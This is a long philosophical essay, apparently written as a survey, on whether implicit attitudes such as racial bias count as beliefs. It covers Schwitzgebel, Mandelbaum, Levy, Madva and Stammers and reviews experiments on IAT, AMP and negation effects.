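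Marley-Payne objects that the opinions people express are often not so responsive to evidence. In one of his examples, no description of cruelty in the meat industry would change what Rich says about eating meat, but visiting a slaughterhouse would. Sam, a teenager, says he can get a good job without working hard, and he would accept a warning about the job market from his friends but not from his family. If a belief had to respond immediately to all the evidence, neither Rich nor Sam would believe what he says. Gendler could require only that a belief respond to some evidence, but then Juliet's automatic reactions might qualify too. She can come to see a Black applicant as intelligent, even if it takes her longer. But this shows only that her opinion of one applicant responds to evidence, and her general tendency to expect less of Black people may not have changed.

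Zimmerman supports the same answer by considering how we criticise people. If a man absent-mindedly takes his rubbish to where the bin used to be, it would be odd to call him ignorant or argue with him about where the bin is, as we might if he believed it was still there. Schwitzgebel replies that our reactions to such people are mixed. We would not try to convince Juliet that the races are equal, because she already accepts the arguments. But we might criticise her for her assumptions about Black students, and reminding her of the evidence at the right moment might stop her acting on them. We could praise her for assessing the research well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions.

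### In between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel's answer relies on dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the example of someone who believes the ice on a pond is dangerously thin. She tells other people so, agrees when they say it and draws conclusions from it. She also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns other skaters. Someone could have some of these dispositions and lack others.

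People sometimes have an excuse for not reacting as a belief would lead us to expect. If someone fails to warn other skaters because the sun is in her eyes, or because she would enjoy seeing them fall in, this does not count against her believing that the ice is thin. But there must be a limit to such excuses, or we could use them to defend any claim about what anyone believes. Schwitzgebel concludes that some people have only part of the set of dispositions that goes with a belief, and no excuse for lacking the rest. Cases range from having all the dispositions to having none, with no sharp boundary, so "believes" is vague, like "tall".

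Saying that a man is five feet eleven is more informative than saying whether he is tall. If Villia is scrupulously honest except about her dating life, it is better to say that than to call her honest or dishonest. Schwitzgebel recommends describing Juliet in similar detail rather than just saying whether she believes the races are equally intelligent. A simple answer may be good enough for a limited purpose. If we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes the races are equally intelligent. If a Black student asks a friend whether to take Juliet's class, the friend can reasonably say that Juliet doesn't think Black people are as smart as white people. But neither answer is accurate as a general description.

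Saying that Juliet is 60 per cent confident in racial equality would not help either. Someone with that level of confidence would hedge when arguing for it, and Juliet doesn't. A single number cannot describe how her dispositions vary from one kind of situation to another.

Schwitzgebel thinks other theories of belief should also allow for in-between cases. For instance, if a belief is a state with a certain functional role, a state could play only part of that role. But even a complete description of Juliet's dispositions would not explain why she has this particular mixture of them. Many psychologists would say she has it because she has acquired an association.

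### Mandelbaum's argument against associations

On the associative account, thinking of a Black person leads Juliet to think of low ability, or to have a slightly negative feeling, much as thinking of salt leads to thinking of pepper. Psychologists call an automatic evaluation like this an implicit attitude. They usually measure it indirectly, for instance by timing how quickly people sort faces and words into categories. An association, unlike a belief, is neither true nor false, so if this account is right, Juliet's only belief on the subject is that the races are equally intelligent.

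In *Attitude, Inference, Association*, Mandelbaum (2014) argues that this account is wrong. He distinguishes three things that psychologists mean by "association": a way of learning, a structure that links ideas in the mind, and a way of moving from one thought to another. People can learn propositions by association. According to a story that is probably untrue, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students shuffled their papers whenever he wrote on the right side of the board. Skinner might have learned from this to connect two propositional thoughts, that he was writing on the right and that the students were restless. So even if Juliet acquired her attitude by repeatedly seeing Black people in certain roles, that does not show that it is an association.

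According to Mandelbaum, the way to find out whether a state is an association is to see what changes it. Someone who usually goes to the pub at ten o'clock may think of beer whenever it is ten. She might accept an excellent argument against drinking and still think of beer, though now she may feel guilty as well. To break the link, she has to change what goes with what. She can repeatedly encounter one of the two things without the other, which psychologists call extinction. Or, if the link is between a thing and a feeling, she can pair the thing with an opposite feeling, which they call counterconditioning. Mandelbaum's argument, in outline, is:

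1. Only extinction and counterconditioning can change an association.
2. Some implicit attitudes change in response to arguments or other information, in ways that extinction and counterconditioning cannot explain.
3. So those implicit attitudes are not associations.

The evidence for the second premise is experimental. In one experiment, people who read strong arguments for hiring Black professors showed less implicit bias than people who read weak arguments, although both texts mentioned Black professors equally often. In another, people came to like a stranger after learning that he was disliked by someone they disliked. If they had simply added the two negative feelings together, they should have disliked him more. They seem instead to have reasoned that the enemy of their enemy was their friend.

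Mandelbaum suggests that people with biases like Juliet's have an unconscious belief built up from concepts as a sentence is built up from words. In her case, it might be the belief that Black people are less intelligent. On this view, she believes this and also believes that the races are equal. He claims that unconscious beliefs can respond to evidence, whereas associations cannot. The response need not be reasonable, since people often cling to conscious beliefs despite the evidence too.

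Mandelbaum also allows that the unconscious belief might produce associations. Someone who often thinks that dogs sleep on tables will probably come to link dogs with tables. Evidence that Juliet links Black people with low ability would therefore fit both his view and the associative one.

The experiments on arguments and enemies would show at most that some implicit attitudes have propositional structure. Imaginings, suppositions and wishes also have propositional structure, but they are not beliefs. Mandelbaum concedes that some philosophers will not call a state a belief unless it meets certain norms, such as aiming at the truth. He says they can call it a "Structured Thought" instead, which would serve just as well as a "Structured Belief" against the associative account. He also accepts that someone could reject that account without adopting his own.

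Mandelbaum prefers the word "belief" because these states function as beliefs do. They combine with other beliefs to produce new ones, they can respond to evidence, and they combine with desires to produce action. If Juliet thinks that Black applicants are less intelligent and wants an intelligent office manager, we can predict that she will tend to favour the other applicants. But Mandelbaum also says that these unconscious states and conscious judgments are different natural kinds, although people call both beliefs. If so, Juliet's unconscious state and her conscious judgment are less alike than the phrase "two beliefs" suggests.

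He also admits that he is simplifying when he treats implicit attitudes as a single phenomenon. The results of different implicit bias tests often agree only weakly, and they may have different causes. Evidence about the state that one test measures might therefore be weak evidence about the state that affects Juliet's grading.

### Separate stores of belief

Mandelbaum argues that both of Juliet's supposed beliefs can survive, even if both respond to evidence, because the mind does not keep all of a person's beliefs together. He has developed this view, called fragmentation, with Jake Quilty-Dunn and with Joseph Bendaña. It allows a person to have contradictory beliefs in different fragments. David Lewis had used the same idea to explain his own inconsistent beliefs about a street and a railway. In Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Against dispositionalism* (2017), a person with an implicit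 racial bias has an egalitarian belief in the fragment she uses for conscious planning and speech, and a racist belief in another fragment that affects her less deliberate behaviour.

Juliet is a harder case for this view than Lewis, because she knows about the conflict. Mandelbaum suggests that two fragments can merge if both are active at the same time. When Juliet notices that a good essay has surprised her, she is presumably drawing on both fragments, so we might expect her to resolve the contradiction then.

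Mandelbaum could explain why Juliet doesn't with his further suggestion that people have many copies of the same belief, each linked to the circumstances in which they acquired it. Juliet might give up the copy she uses when marking essays but keep others that affect her when she interviews applicants or talks to a cashier. This would also explain why an argument can reduce a bias in an experiment even though such biases are hard to get rid of in everyday life.

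But this explanation could account for almost any result. If an argument changes what Juliet does, we can say it reached the relevant copy, and if it doesn't, we can say there is another copy it didn't reach. Mandelbaum says we cannot know in advance whether new information will change an old copy or create a new one. The explanation would be easier to test if it predicted which settings share a copy, because a change in one setting should then also appear in the others.

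### Patchy endorsements

In *Neither Fish nor Fowl*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2014) agrees with Mandelbaum that implicit attitudes are not mere associations, but denies that they are beliefs. He calls them "patchy endorsements". By "endorsement" he means that their content represents things as being a certain way, not that the person approves of it. They are patchy because they take part in only some of the inferences that beliefs take part in. In a blog post, *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, he adds that they also take part in some inferences that beliefs do not, and sometimes respond to information that should make no difference.

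People will pay more for clothing that a celebrity they like has worn, but washing the clothing reduces this premium. An association does not easily explain this, because people generally feel positively about washing. They seem to have unconsciously inferred that the washing removed something of the celebrity. But people are also uneasy about a substance labeled "not poison", as though the "not" had no effect on the state behind their reaction. Levy thinks such states lack too much of what we expect of a belief to count as beliefs.

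On Levy's view, then, Juliet believes that the races are equal. She also has a patchy endorsement of a false claim, such as that Black people are less intelligent, but she does not believe it.

Mandelbaum has replied to two of Levy's arguments. Levy asked what belief could cause small, unreflective actions, such as sitting slightly farther from someone. Mandelbaum answers that a belief that the person is dangerous, together with a desire to be safe, could cause them. Levy also pointed out that people do not assert the contents of their implicit attitudes. Mandelbaum thinks this would matter only if belief were more closely connected to assertion than it is.

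Levy thinks that how we classify Juliet's attitude affects whether we should blame her for what it causes. He argues that people's intuitions about blame are suited to actions that come from beliefs and desires. When an implicit attitude affects an action, observers tend to attribute the action to an unconscious belief, so they may misjudge how blameworthy the person is. This does not excuse Juliet entirely, because Levy allows that someone who discovers she has an implicit attitude may then be obliged to do something about it, and could be responsible for failing to try.

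### Whether John is a mason

Levy places implicit attitudes somewhere between association and belief. In *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs*, the philosopher Alex Madva (2015) argues for a more precise test: a belief must be sensitive to the logical form of the person's other thoughts. It must respond to what the person thinks about something, including whether they affirm or deny it, and not merely to which things they are thinking about.

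Madva imagines Madeleine, whose friend Theo is telling her that Mason, another close friend, is a john (a man who pays for sex). She is not listening properly, remembers only that Theo mentioned "Mason" and "John", and asks what sort of mason John is. Theo says that John is not a mason. If she then realises her mistake, her beliefs are not unusual, since anyone can mishear. But she might instead ask again what sort of mason he is. The more firmly Theo denies that John is a mason, the more she treats him as one. Something in her is responding to "John" and "mason" occurring together, whatever Theo says about them.

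If Theo had said that John *was* a mason, her question would have sounded sensible. But she would have asked it whatever he said, just as a stopped clock shows the same time whatever the time is. To distinguish a belief from a state like this, we need to know how it would respond if the information were different. Madva proposes two conditions that a belief must meet:

- It must respond differently to thoughts that differ in logical form, such as "John is a mason" and "John is not a mason".
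- It must respond similarly to thoughts that have the same logical form, such as "My granddaughter is a comedian" and "A comedian, my granddaughter!"

Madva's two conditions allow for mistakes when a person is tired or distracted or the thoughts are complicated, and they demand much less than Gendler's requirement of immediate revision. Suppose Madeleine hears Theo correctly but refuses to believe what he says about Mason and accuses Theo of spreading rumours. She may be ignoring good evidence, but she has understood the claim and rejected it because it conflicts with her belief that none of her friends is a john. That belief can therefore be stubborn and still meet the conditions.

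Suppose Juliet tells herself "Black students are not less bright" before she marks their essays. If her automatic attitude were an unconscious belief that they are less bright, this thought would contradict it, and she might become less confident in the belief, dismiss the thought, or try to reconcile the two. If her attitude instead responds only to which ideas occur together, the thought might strengthen it by pairing "Black students" with "less bright" again. Madva thinks implicit attitudes probably work in this second way. In one experiment he cites, people who repeatedly rejected racial stereotypes became more biased, while those who affirmed the opposite of the stereotypes became less biased.

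These results do not settle the matter, because the two groups differed both in the statements they were given and in what they did with them. Madva points out that a better test would also ask people to reject the opposite of a stereotype. If rejecting "Black students are bright" reduced bias as much as affirming it did, this would be good evidence that the attitude does not depend on whether a statement is affirmed or rejected. He also predicts that reading "Bob is a mailman or a murderer" would worsen an implicit attitude towards Bob about as much as reading "Bob is a mailman and a murderer", even if the reader later learned that Bob was not a murderer.

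Madva therefore needs another explanation for Mandelbaum's evidence that arguments change implicit attitudes. He compares the effect with persuading someone to stand up to lower her blood pressure reading. The argument lowers the reading by getting her to stand, but her blood pressure doesn't respond to the argument itself. Similarly, a strong argument for hiring Black professors may lead readers to have many favourable thoughts about Black people, and repeatedly pairing Black people with pleasant feelings may change the attitude. The psychologists who ran the experiment on strong and weak arguments explained it in much the same way. Madva adds that such effects might be brief, or might come from people controlling their responses better, without any change in the attitude.

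If this is right, Mandelbaum's first premise needs qualifying. Perhaps only extinction and counterconditioning can change an association directly, but an argument could still change it by causing one of them. The result about a disliked person's enemy is harder to explain this way, because both pieces of information were negative. Madva could say that people first reasoned, perhaps consciously, that the stranger was probably likeable, and then felt more warmly towards him. Mandelbaum could agree that people reasoned and still disagree about whether the implicit attitude took part in the reasoning or changed only as a result.

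Madva suggests ways to test his indirect explanation. Researchers could, for example, have people read good things about Bob while they were in a bad mood. If their implicit attitude to Bob followed their mood and not the information, that would support the explanation. If it followed the information, the explanation would be much less plausible.

Madva concludes that Juliet believes the races are equal, and that her automatic attitude is neither a belief nor a mere association. Such attitudes seem to respond to the meanings of words and images, and perhaps to the order in which people encounter them, but not to logical relations. He stresses that the evidence is incomplete. An attitude that passed his test by being sensitive to logical form would not necessarily be a belief, since hopes and suppositions can be sensitive to it too. But if Juliet's attitude failed the test, she would probably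 do more to overcome her bias by practising new reactions than by rehearsing arguments that already convince her.

### Overlap between beliefs and implicit attitudes

Levy's view faces a different challenge from the philosopher Sophie Stammers. Stammers (2017), in *A Patchier Picture Still*, argues that responsiveness to reasons does not separate implicit attitudes from beliefs. If both have propositional structure, and some implicit attitudes respond to each kind of content that beliefs respond to, then the difference can only be one of degree. To keep them apart, she argues, Levy has to make two claims:

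1. Every belief responds to content more often than every implicit attitude does.
2. The gap between the least responsive belief and the most responsive implicit attitude is large enough to justify treating them as different kinds.

Both claims would be false if even one belief responded less than one implicit attitude, and Stammers thinks many do. One of her examples is Nishad, who wears a lucky charm although he also believes that physical objects have no power to bring luck. Another comes from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up believing that women cannot think abstractly, and he still believes it after a year at college with women who do so all the time.

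Some implicit attitudes have wide effects on what people think. A bias in favour of men at work can affect a manager's beliefs about whom to hire, promote and praise. Levy would say that these effects are not proper inferences if they leave out too many of the manager's other beliefs, such as that men and women are equally able. Stammers answers that people often ignore relevant beliefs in ordinary inferences too. Lewis could draw conclusions from two of his beliefs about the street and the railway only because he overlooked the third.

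Stammers concludes that beliefs and implicit attitudes lie on a continuum, with ordinary beliefs at one end, very unresponsive implicit attitudes at the other, and a mixture in the middle. If Juliet's attitude lies in the middle, it may respond to evidence better than Solomon's belief does. We don't accept that ignoring evidence excuses Solomon, so we should not excuse Juliet on the grounds of her patchy attitude alone. Stammers allows that consciousness, control or a person's willingness to affirm a state might still distinguish the two kinds, though she doubts these differences are clear-cut either.

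These examples are a good reason not to define belief by a minimum amount of responsiveness, but they are less effective against a distinction based on how a state responds. If we told Solomon that a woman had proved a difficult theorem, he might say that she must have had help. He would be explaining the evidence away, but he would understand it and see that it conflicts with his belief. A person who feels uneasy about a label that reads "not poison" is not explaining anything away. Solomon's belief would pass Madva's test however little evidence he accepted, while the uneasiness might fail it.

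Stammers cites evidence that some unconscious states respond to negation and even to arithmetic. In some of these experiments, researchers flashed instructions or sums too quickly for people to notice, yet these still affected people's responses. The experiments show that unconscious processing can be more sophisticated than Levy suggests. But a brief response to a sum is very different from a lasting attitude like Juliet's, and the two need not work in the same way.

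Levy could also say that beliefs ought to respond to reasons, even if they often do not, while implicit attitudes are under no such requirement. Stammers replies that Levy cannot explain this difference, since he thinks both have the structure needed to respond. But something other than structure could explain it. Smithies, for example, holds that a state is subject to this requirement only if its content can surface in conscious judgment. Juliet would never judge that Black people are less intelligent, so on his account she does not believe it, however well her attitude combines with her other mental states.

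### Stored representations or patterns of dispositions

Mandelbaum and Schwitzgebel disagree about Juliet partly because they disagree about what belief is. Mandelbaum takes a belief to be a stored representation that plays a certain role in the mind, while Schwitzgebel takes it to be a pattern of dispositions, whatever underlies them. Representationalists often describe believing as having a sentence in one's "belief box". Schwitzgebel objects that, on this view, we could know everything about how Juliet acts, feels and reasons and still not know what she believes, because we would not know which sentences were in the box. He thinks that once we have described her dispositions, there is nothing more to learn about what she believes.

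Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that this misunderstands the metaphor. It was meant to explain how someone can believe, hope or doubt the same thing by standing in different relations to the same representation. It implies nothing about how many places the mind has for storing beliefs. They also think cases seem in between because we have not described them in enough detail. For example, someone who is gradually forgetting an acquaintance's name may still recognise it long after she can no longer recall it. The representation is still there, but fewer processes have access to it. Similarly, Juliet may have two definite beliefs, each guiding only some of what she does. They accept that ordinary people would often have trouble saying what she believes, and conclude that we should rely on psychology instead.

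They give several reasons for thinking that beliefs are representations, one of which concerns causes. A glass does not break merely because it is fragile; something has to hit it. Similarly, they argue, Juliet's disposition to underrate Black students cannot produce a low mark unless some mental event occurs, such as the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist might answer that the cause is whatever underlies the disposition. But if this is a brain state, no one has found a kind of brain state that corresponds to a particular belief. If it is a psychological state, it is probably a representation, and the dispositionalist has accepted her opponent's explanation.

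Another reason is that behaviour depends on how people represent things. People sort cards faster and make fewer mistakes when told to collect the spades and clubs than when told to collect the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, which are the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the extra negations in the second representation. A dispositionalist who says that the two groups have different dispositions only restates the result. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar point about people who believe something of a thing under one name but not under another. Such people have two representations of the thing and do not know that both represent it. Lois Lane's beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent would be an example. Representations can also be true or false, as beliefs are, whereas it is hard to see how a disposition could be.

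In reply to this kind of argument, Schwitzgebel argues in a blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), that it is too early to commit to representations, since cognitive scientists still disagree about whether the mind uses something like sentences, something like maps, or neither. He also argues that a theory of belief should address what we care about when we ask what people believe. A Black student who is deciding whether to take Juliet's class wants to know how she will treat him, not how her mind stores information.

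Schwitzgebel's later chapter, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), sets out three problems for representationalists. The first is to say which representation causes a given action. When Juliet gives an essay a low mark, the cause might be the representation that Black students are less bright, that this student is probably weak, that students like him struggle with logic, or any of many others, and there may be no fact about which it was. The second is to say which of a person's countless tacit beliefs, such as those about the number of planets, she has actually stored. The third is to explain beliefs that change gradually and cases that fall between believing and not believing.

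Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer the problem about planets by saying that people can use a stored belief faster than one they have to infer, other things being equal, so psychologists could use speed to find out which beliefs are stored. But other things are often not equal. As they admit, someone may take longer to remember an old password, which she has stored, than to judge that there are more atoms in the universe than there have been presidents named Bush, which she has probably never considered.

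The argument about causes is also weaker than it looks. Schwitzgebel can agree that something in Juliet's mind or brain causes each of her reactions without agreeing that it is a representation that Black people are less intelligent. Villia's honesty presumably has causes in her brain too, but it would be surprising if they included a stored sentence such as "Be honest except about dating". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that we can use character traits to predict behaviour without knowing the mechanism. They want a theory of belief to identify the mechanism as well, but it is an empirical question whether that mechanism consists of representations that match the beliefs we ascribe.

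Schwitzgebel would give up dispositionalism if scientists found one particular structure that people have when they believe, say, that their daughter is at school. If the structure for believing in racial equality then turned up in Juliet's mind alongside the structure for believing the opposite, there would be a strong case that she believes both.

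## Experiments on whether automatic attitudes have propositional form

Madva's test for belief was whether a state responds differently to thoughts such as "Bob is cruel" and "Bob is not cruel". A mere association should respond to both in the same way. Since the early 2000s psychologists have run experiments on this difference, often with invented people of whom participants have no prior opinion. They do not just ask participants what they think of Bob, because the dispute is about automatic evaluations, which may differ from the ones people state.

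### Two indirect tests

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort things. In a version that measures attitudes to Bob, participants press a left or right key to sort pictures and words that appear one at a time. The pictures show Bob or other people, and the words are positive or negative. In one stage, pictures of Bob share a key with positive words, and in another they share a key with negative words. Someone who likes Bob should be faster in the stage that pairs him with positive words.

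Suppose she takes 700 milliseconds on average when Bob shares a key with positive words and 800 when he shares one with negative words. The usual scoring method divides the difference by the standard deviation of her response times, which measures how much they vary. If the standard deviation is 250 milliseconds, her score is 0.4 in Bob's favour. The score is relative, because she was sorting Bob against other people.

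In the Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP), a participant sees a picture of Bob for a fraction of a second, followed by a symbol that means nothing to her, usually a Chinese character. She has to say whether the character is more or less pleasant than average, and the instructions warn her not to let the picture influence her. People who like Bob tend to find the character more pleasant, apparently because they mistake their feeling about him for a feeling about the character.

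Researchers disagree about what these tests measure. On the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that much of the variation in scores on the race IAT, which uses Black and white faces, is measurement error. After he corrects for it, the scores correlate highly with the attitudes people report, so he sees no evidence that the test detects anything people could not report. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites similar findings, along with studies in which people controlled or faked their scores. Hughes, Cummins and Hussey (2023) found that effects on the AMP came largely from people who knew that the pictures were influencing their answers.

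Random error is a bigger problem for describing one person than for comparing groups. Juliet's score on a race IAT may be a poor guide to how she will treat her students. But if an experimenter tells one randomly chosen group that Bob is cruel and another that he is not, random error should largely average out. The other criticism is harder to avoid. Someone who consciously thinks Bob is cruel might be slow to sort him with positive words for that reason. The test would then be an indirect measure of her conscious opinion, and it would be unsurprising if the score depended on the word "not".

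### Learning to say no

The early experiments on negation favoured associative accounts of automatic attitudes. In *On the Inexplicability of the Implicit*, DeCoster and colleagues (2006) had people form impressions from information that included negations. Their later statements reflected the negations, but their results on indirect tests did not.

Gawronski and colleagues (2008), in *When "Just Say No" Is Not Enough*, tried to change attitudes that people already had. In one experiment on gender and another on race, participants practised answering "no" to pairings that fitted a stereotype or "yes" to pairings that contradicted it. This is the work Madva cited, in which rejecting stereotypes made people more biased.

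But repeatedly pressing a key marked "no" is not much like considering a claim and rejecting it. After a while, participants may respond to the look of the words without thinking about whether, say, women are worse at leading. The participants had also known the stereotypes for most of their lives, so even if their bias were a belief, it might survive an hour of key-pressing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to reduce bias than about what form bias takes.

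### Words about Bob too brief to notice

Another way to look for pure associations is to prevent people from forming any proposition. Some psychologists, including Jan De Houwer, hold that seeing two things together changes people's attitudes only if they consciously notice the connection and form a proposition about it. Their opponents hold that there are two kinds of learning, one of which links ideas automatically, whether or not the person notices that they go together. If the opponents are right, words flashed too quickly to be consciously seen should still affect people's attitudes.

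Rydell and colleagues (2006) reported this in *Of Two Minds*. Participants learned about a man called Bob over 200 trials. On each trial, a positive or negative word flashed for 25 milliseconds, followed by Bob's picture and then a sentence describing something he might have done. The participant guessed whether the behaviour was typical of him and was told whether she was right. For some participants, the feedback in the first 100 trials showed that Bob was good, while every flashed word was negative. In the next 100 trials, the feedback showed that he was bad, and every flashed word was positive. The other participants had the two halves in the opposite order.

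After each half, participants rated Bob and took an IAT. Their ratings followed his behaviour, but their IAT scores followed the flashed words, so they seemed to like him in one way while disliking him in another. They could hardly have reasoned from words they did not know they had seen. For years other researchers considered this some of the strongest evidence that people learn attitudes in two different ways.

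Heycke, Haaf and Stahl repeated the study twice in 2018, registering their plans in advance. In Cologne they tested 51 people on a German version. The ratings followed Bob's behaviour, as before. Participants then had to pick out the 20 flashed words from a list of 40. They found 12.5 on average, when guessing would give 10, so they must have noticed some of the words. For the second replication, the researchers used the original English material and first tested how briefly the words had to appear for people to do no better than chance. The IAT scores did not follow the flashed words in either study.

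The original evidence that nobody had seen the flashed words was also flawed. Heycke explains in a dissertation that four of the supposedly new words in the recognition test, including "candy" and "gun", had appeared in the descriptions of Bob's behaviour. Participants may have picked these words because they remembered reading them, which would have made their recognition of the flashed words look worse than it was.

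*Of Two Minds: A registered replication* later tested 593 people in four countries and three languages, using words flashed for 13 to 27 milliseconds. It concluded that the original effect is "replicably non-replicable". Because its sample was more than ten times the original, this is strong evidence that the flashed words did not produce a separate attitude.

Other evidence for learning without awareness is mixed. Heycke combined 37 results from experiments in which one member of each pair appeared very briefly. The average effect was a moderate 0.45 standard deviations, but the pattern of significant results suggested that the evidence for it was weak. In six experiments by Stahl and colleagues, people identified the briefly shown items slightly more often than chance, but their attitudes to those items did not change.

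Högden and colleagues hid pictures more effectively by showing a picture to one eye and a rapidly changing pattern to the other, which can keep the picture out of awareness for nearly two seconds. In four studies, pairing the picture with something pleasant or unpleasant changed people's attitudes only when they could see the picture.

Hütter and colleagues tested whether people can have feelings about a picture without remembering whether it had appeared with something good or bad. They gave two groups different instructions about how to answer from memory and from feeling, then used a statistical model to estimate how often this happened. They found such feelings in four experiments, and the later studies combined still show a small effect. But Hütter and De Houwer got the same result from people who had only read which things would go together and never saw them paired. These people must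 have consciously understood the pairings when they read them, even if they later forgot them. So feelings without memory do not show that anyone learned without awareness.

These failures make it less likely that implicit attitudes arise from links that form unnoticed. They do not show that the attitudes are propositional, because an associationist can say that links form only between things a person has noticed. Someone who attends to Bob's good deeds might end up with only a warm feeling linked to his face.

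### Enemies, arguments and conditionals

Mandelbaum's evidence that some implicit attitudes respond to reasoning included two experiments in which participants could see the information. In *Cognitive Consistency and the Formation of Interpersonal Attitudes* (Gawronski and colleagues, 2005), people learned good or bad things about one person, and then whether that person liked or disliked a second one. Both in what they said and on an indirect test, people preferred the second person if someone good liked him or someone bad disliked him.

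The pattern disappeared if people learned about the first man's character only after learning whom he liked. This suggests that people reasoned while taking in the information, and that what they stored was not enough to work out the conclusion afterwards. If they had stored the proposition that the first man dislikes the second, they could have drawn the same conclusion when they later discovered that the first man was a crook. The experiment is therefore better evidence for inference during learning than for the kind of stored state that Stich's criterion for belief would require, one that keeps combining with new beliefs.

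Briñol and colleagues (2009), in *Changing Attitudes on Implicit Versus Explicit Measures*, tested whether the quality of arguments for hiring Black professors affected IAT results. Strong arguments reduced bias more than weak ones only when the circumstances encouraged people to think about what they were reading. Madva's explanation, that strong arguments prompt more pleasant thoughts about Black professors, would also account for this.

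Controlling exactly which words people see makes it easier to separate reasoning from pleasant thoughts. Kurdi and Dunham (2021), in *Sensitivity of implicit evaluations to accurate and erroneous propositional inferences*, did this with conditional statements and 3,928 participants. A participant might read "if you see a blue square, Ibbonif (an invented name) is sincere" and then see either a blue square or a grey blob.

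The statement implies that Ibbonif is sincere if the square appears, but it implies nothing about Ibbonif if the blob appears. Many people nevertheless conclude from the blob that Ibbonif is not sincere, a mistake called denying the antecedent. Participants have seen "Ibbonif" next to "sincere" whichever shape appears, so an attitude that depended only on which words occurred together should be positive in both cases.

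Kurdi and Dunham tested valid reasoning in one study and this mistake in three others. Another study tested a second mistake, affirming the consequent. For example, someone who knows that all sincere people carry blue squares sees a person with a blue square and concludes that the person is sincere. Implicit attitudes, measured with both the IAT and the AMP, reflected the conclusions participants drew, including the mistaken ones. They also differed between participants who made a mistake and those who did not, although both groups had seen the same words and shapes.

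The mistakes are the most useful part of the design. If all the participants had reasoned well, the results might have arisen because the experimenters accidentally put more pleasant material in one condition than in another. An accidental pairing that affects only people who reason badly is much harder to find. The experimenters did not randomly assign people to make mistakes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read. But careless reading alone would not produce an attitude that fits the mistaken conclusion.

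### The effect of "not"

Kurdi and colleagues (2025) returned to negation in four experiments with 6,707 participants. They compared implicit attitudes based on statements that someone had a quality with attitudes based on statements that denied it. The overall effect of negation was 0.67, where zero would mean that "not" made no difference. The effect was 0.23 larger for adjectives with clear opposites, such as "guilty", since someone who is not guilty is innocent. "Romantic" lacks a clear opposite because no single word describes everyone who is not romantic.

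An association between a person and a quality cannot explain the main effect, since "Bob is guilty" and "Bob is not guilty" both mention Bob and guilt. Any slight unpleasantness of the word "not" also cannot explain why a negation makes people dislike someone less, because it would make "not cruel" sound worse than "cruel".

A better reply is that negated sentences are longer and harder to follow, so readers might attend less to the quality mentioned and form a weaker association with it. This could explain why the attitudes were weaker, but not why it would matter whether the adjective has an opposite. The difference makes sense if readers work out what the whole phrase means. They can replace "not guilty" with "innocent" and react to that, but they have no equally definite replacement for "not romantic".

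A mental link from "guilty" to "innocent", like the one from salt to pepper, would be active whether or not the sentence contained "not". To explain why the link has more effect in one sentence than in the other, an associationist has to say that people treat "not" as an instruction to use the opposite. This is already sensitivity to logical form, which Madva had doubted that implicit attitudes have.

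However, negation only weakened the attitudes. It would have reversed them if people simply heard "not guilty" as "innocent" and "not kind" as "unkind". Logic partly explains the lack of reversal, because someone who is not kind might be neither kind nor unkind. But it is harder to explain for adjectives with clear opposites. Perhaps people register both the meaning of the sentence and the mere presence of the word "guilty", and the two have opposite effects on their attitudes. Levy would expect something like this, since he thinks implicit attitudes respond to content only patchily.

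Each participant may instead have responded in an all-or-nothing way, which the average hides. Suppose that seven people in ten reacted to "not guilty" exactly as they would to "innocent", while the other three missed the "not" and reacted as they would to "guilty". The average would look like a weakened reaction to "innocent", although nobody had a weakened reaction. On the first explanation, a single implicit attitude is only partly sensitive to logic, but on the second, an implicit attitude can be fully sensitive to it when the person has understood the sentence.

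### Procedure, process and stored representation

Kurdi and colleagues distinguish three things that earlier writers had often conflated: the experimenter's procedure, the process by which people learn from it, and the representation they store. Their design does not show the form of that representation, so they do not conclude that implicit attitudes are stored as propositions.

| | Associative version | Propositional version |
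|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Show Bob many times with pleasant pictures | Tell people that Bob is kind |
| Process | A link between Bob and a good feeling grows stronger | People conclude that Bob is kind |
| Stored representation | The link between Bob and the good feeling | The thought that Bob is kind |

An answer in one row does not settle the answers in the others. A participant who sees Bob with pleasant pictures may infer from this associative procedure that the experimenter wants her to think well of him. A participant who reads that Bob is kind may understand the sentence, feel warmly towards him, and keep only the warm feeling. The procedure and the process are then propositional, but she stores an association.

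We know most about the procedures that change automatic attitudes. Kurdi and Banaji (2019), in *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements*, ran experiments with 5,317 participants. In immediate tests, telling participants about a new group changed their IAT scores more than repeatedly showing them members of the group paired with good or bad things. This should surprise anyone who thinks implicit attitudes build up slowly from experience. But a statement can quickly change an attitude that doesn't itself have propositional form.

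The experiments with conditionals and negations are evidence about how people form implicit attitudes. To form the attitudes they did, people must at some point have taken account of "if" and "not". But they may have understood the sentences entirely consciously, in which case an ordinary conscious thought was sensitive to logic and the implicit attitude might be only its after-effect. The experiments are therefore consistent with Madva's view that arguments change implicit attitudes indirectly, though they show that the indirect route is far more reliable than the early work on negation suggested.

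Evidence about how an attitude is stored would have to come from how people use it later. Suppose that people come to like Bob because they read that he is trusting, and then learn that he has become a prison guard, a job in which trusting people are a danger to others. If they stored the proposition that he is trusting, it could combine with the new information and lower their opinion of him as a guard. If they stored only a good feeling, the new information would have nothing to combine with, and their opinion of him would stay the same. This test works only if people no longer consciously remember reading that he is trusting, because otherwise they could reach the new conclusion consciously, and the result would not show what the implicit attitude contains.

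Finding that the attitude had changed in this way would be good evidence that it has propositional form, though not yet that it is a belief. The result would also bear on inferential integration, which the existing experiments hardly address. Those experiments show that people's reasoning can produce implicit attitudes, but Stich asked whether people can reason from the state once they have it.

### Whether people are aware of their implicit attitudes

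Psychologists introduced the term "implicit" partly because they thought people could not detect these attitudes through introspection. The main evidence was that scores on indirect tests correlate only weakly with self-reports. But people may answer the two differently for other reasons, such as wanting to look good.

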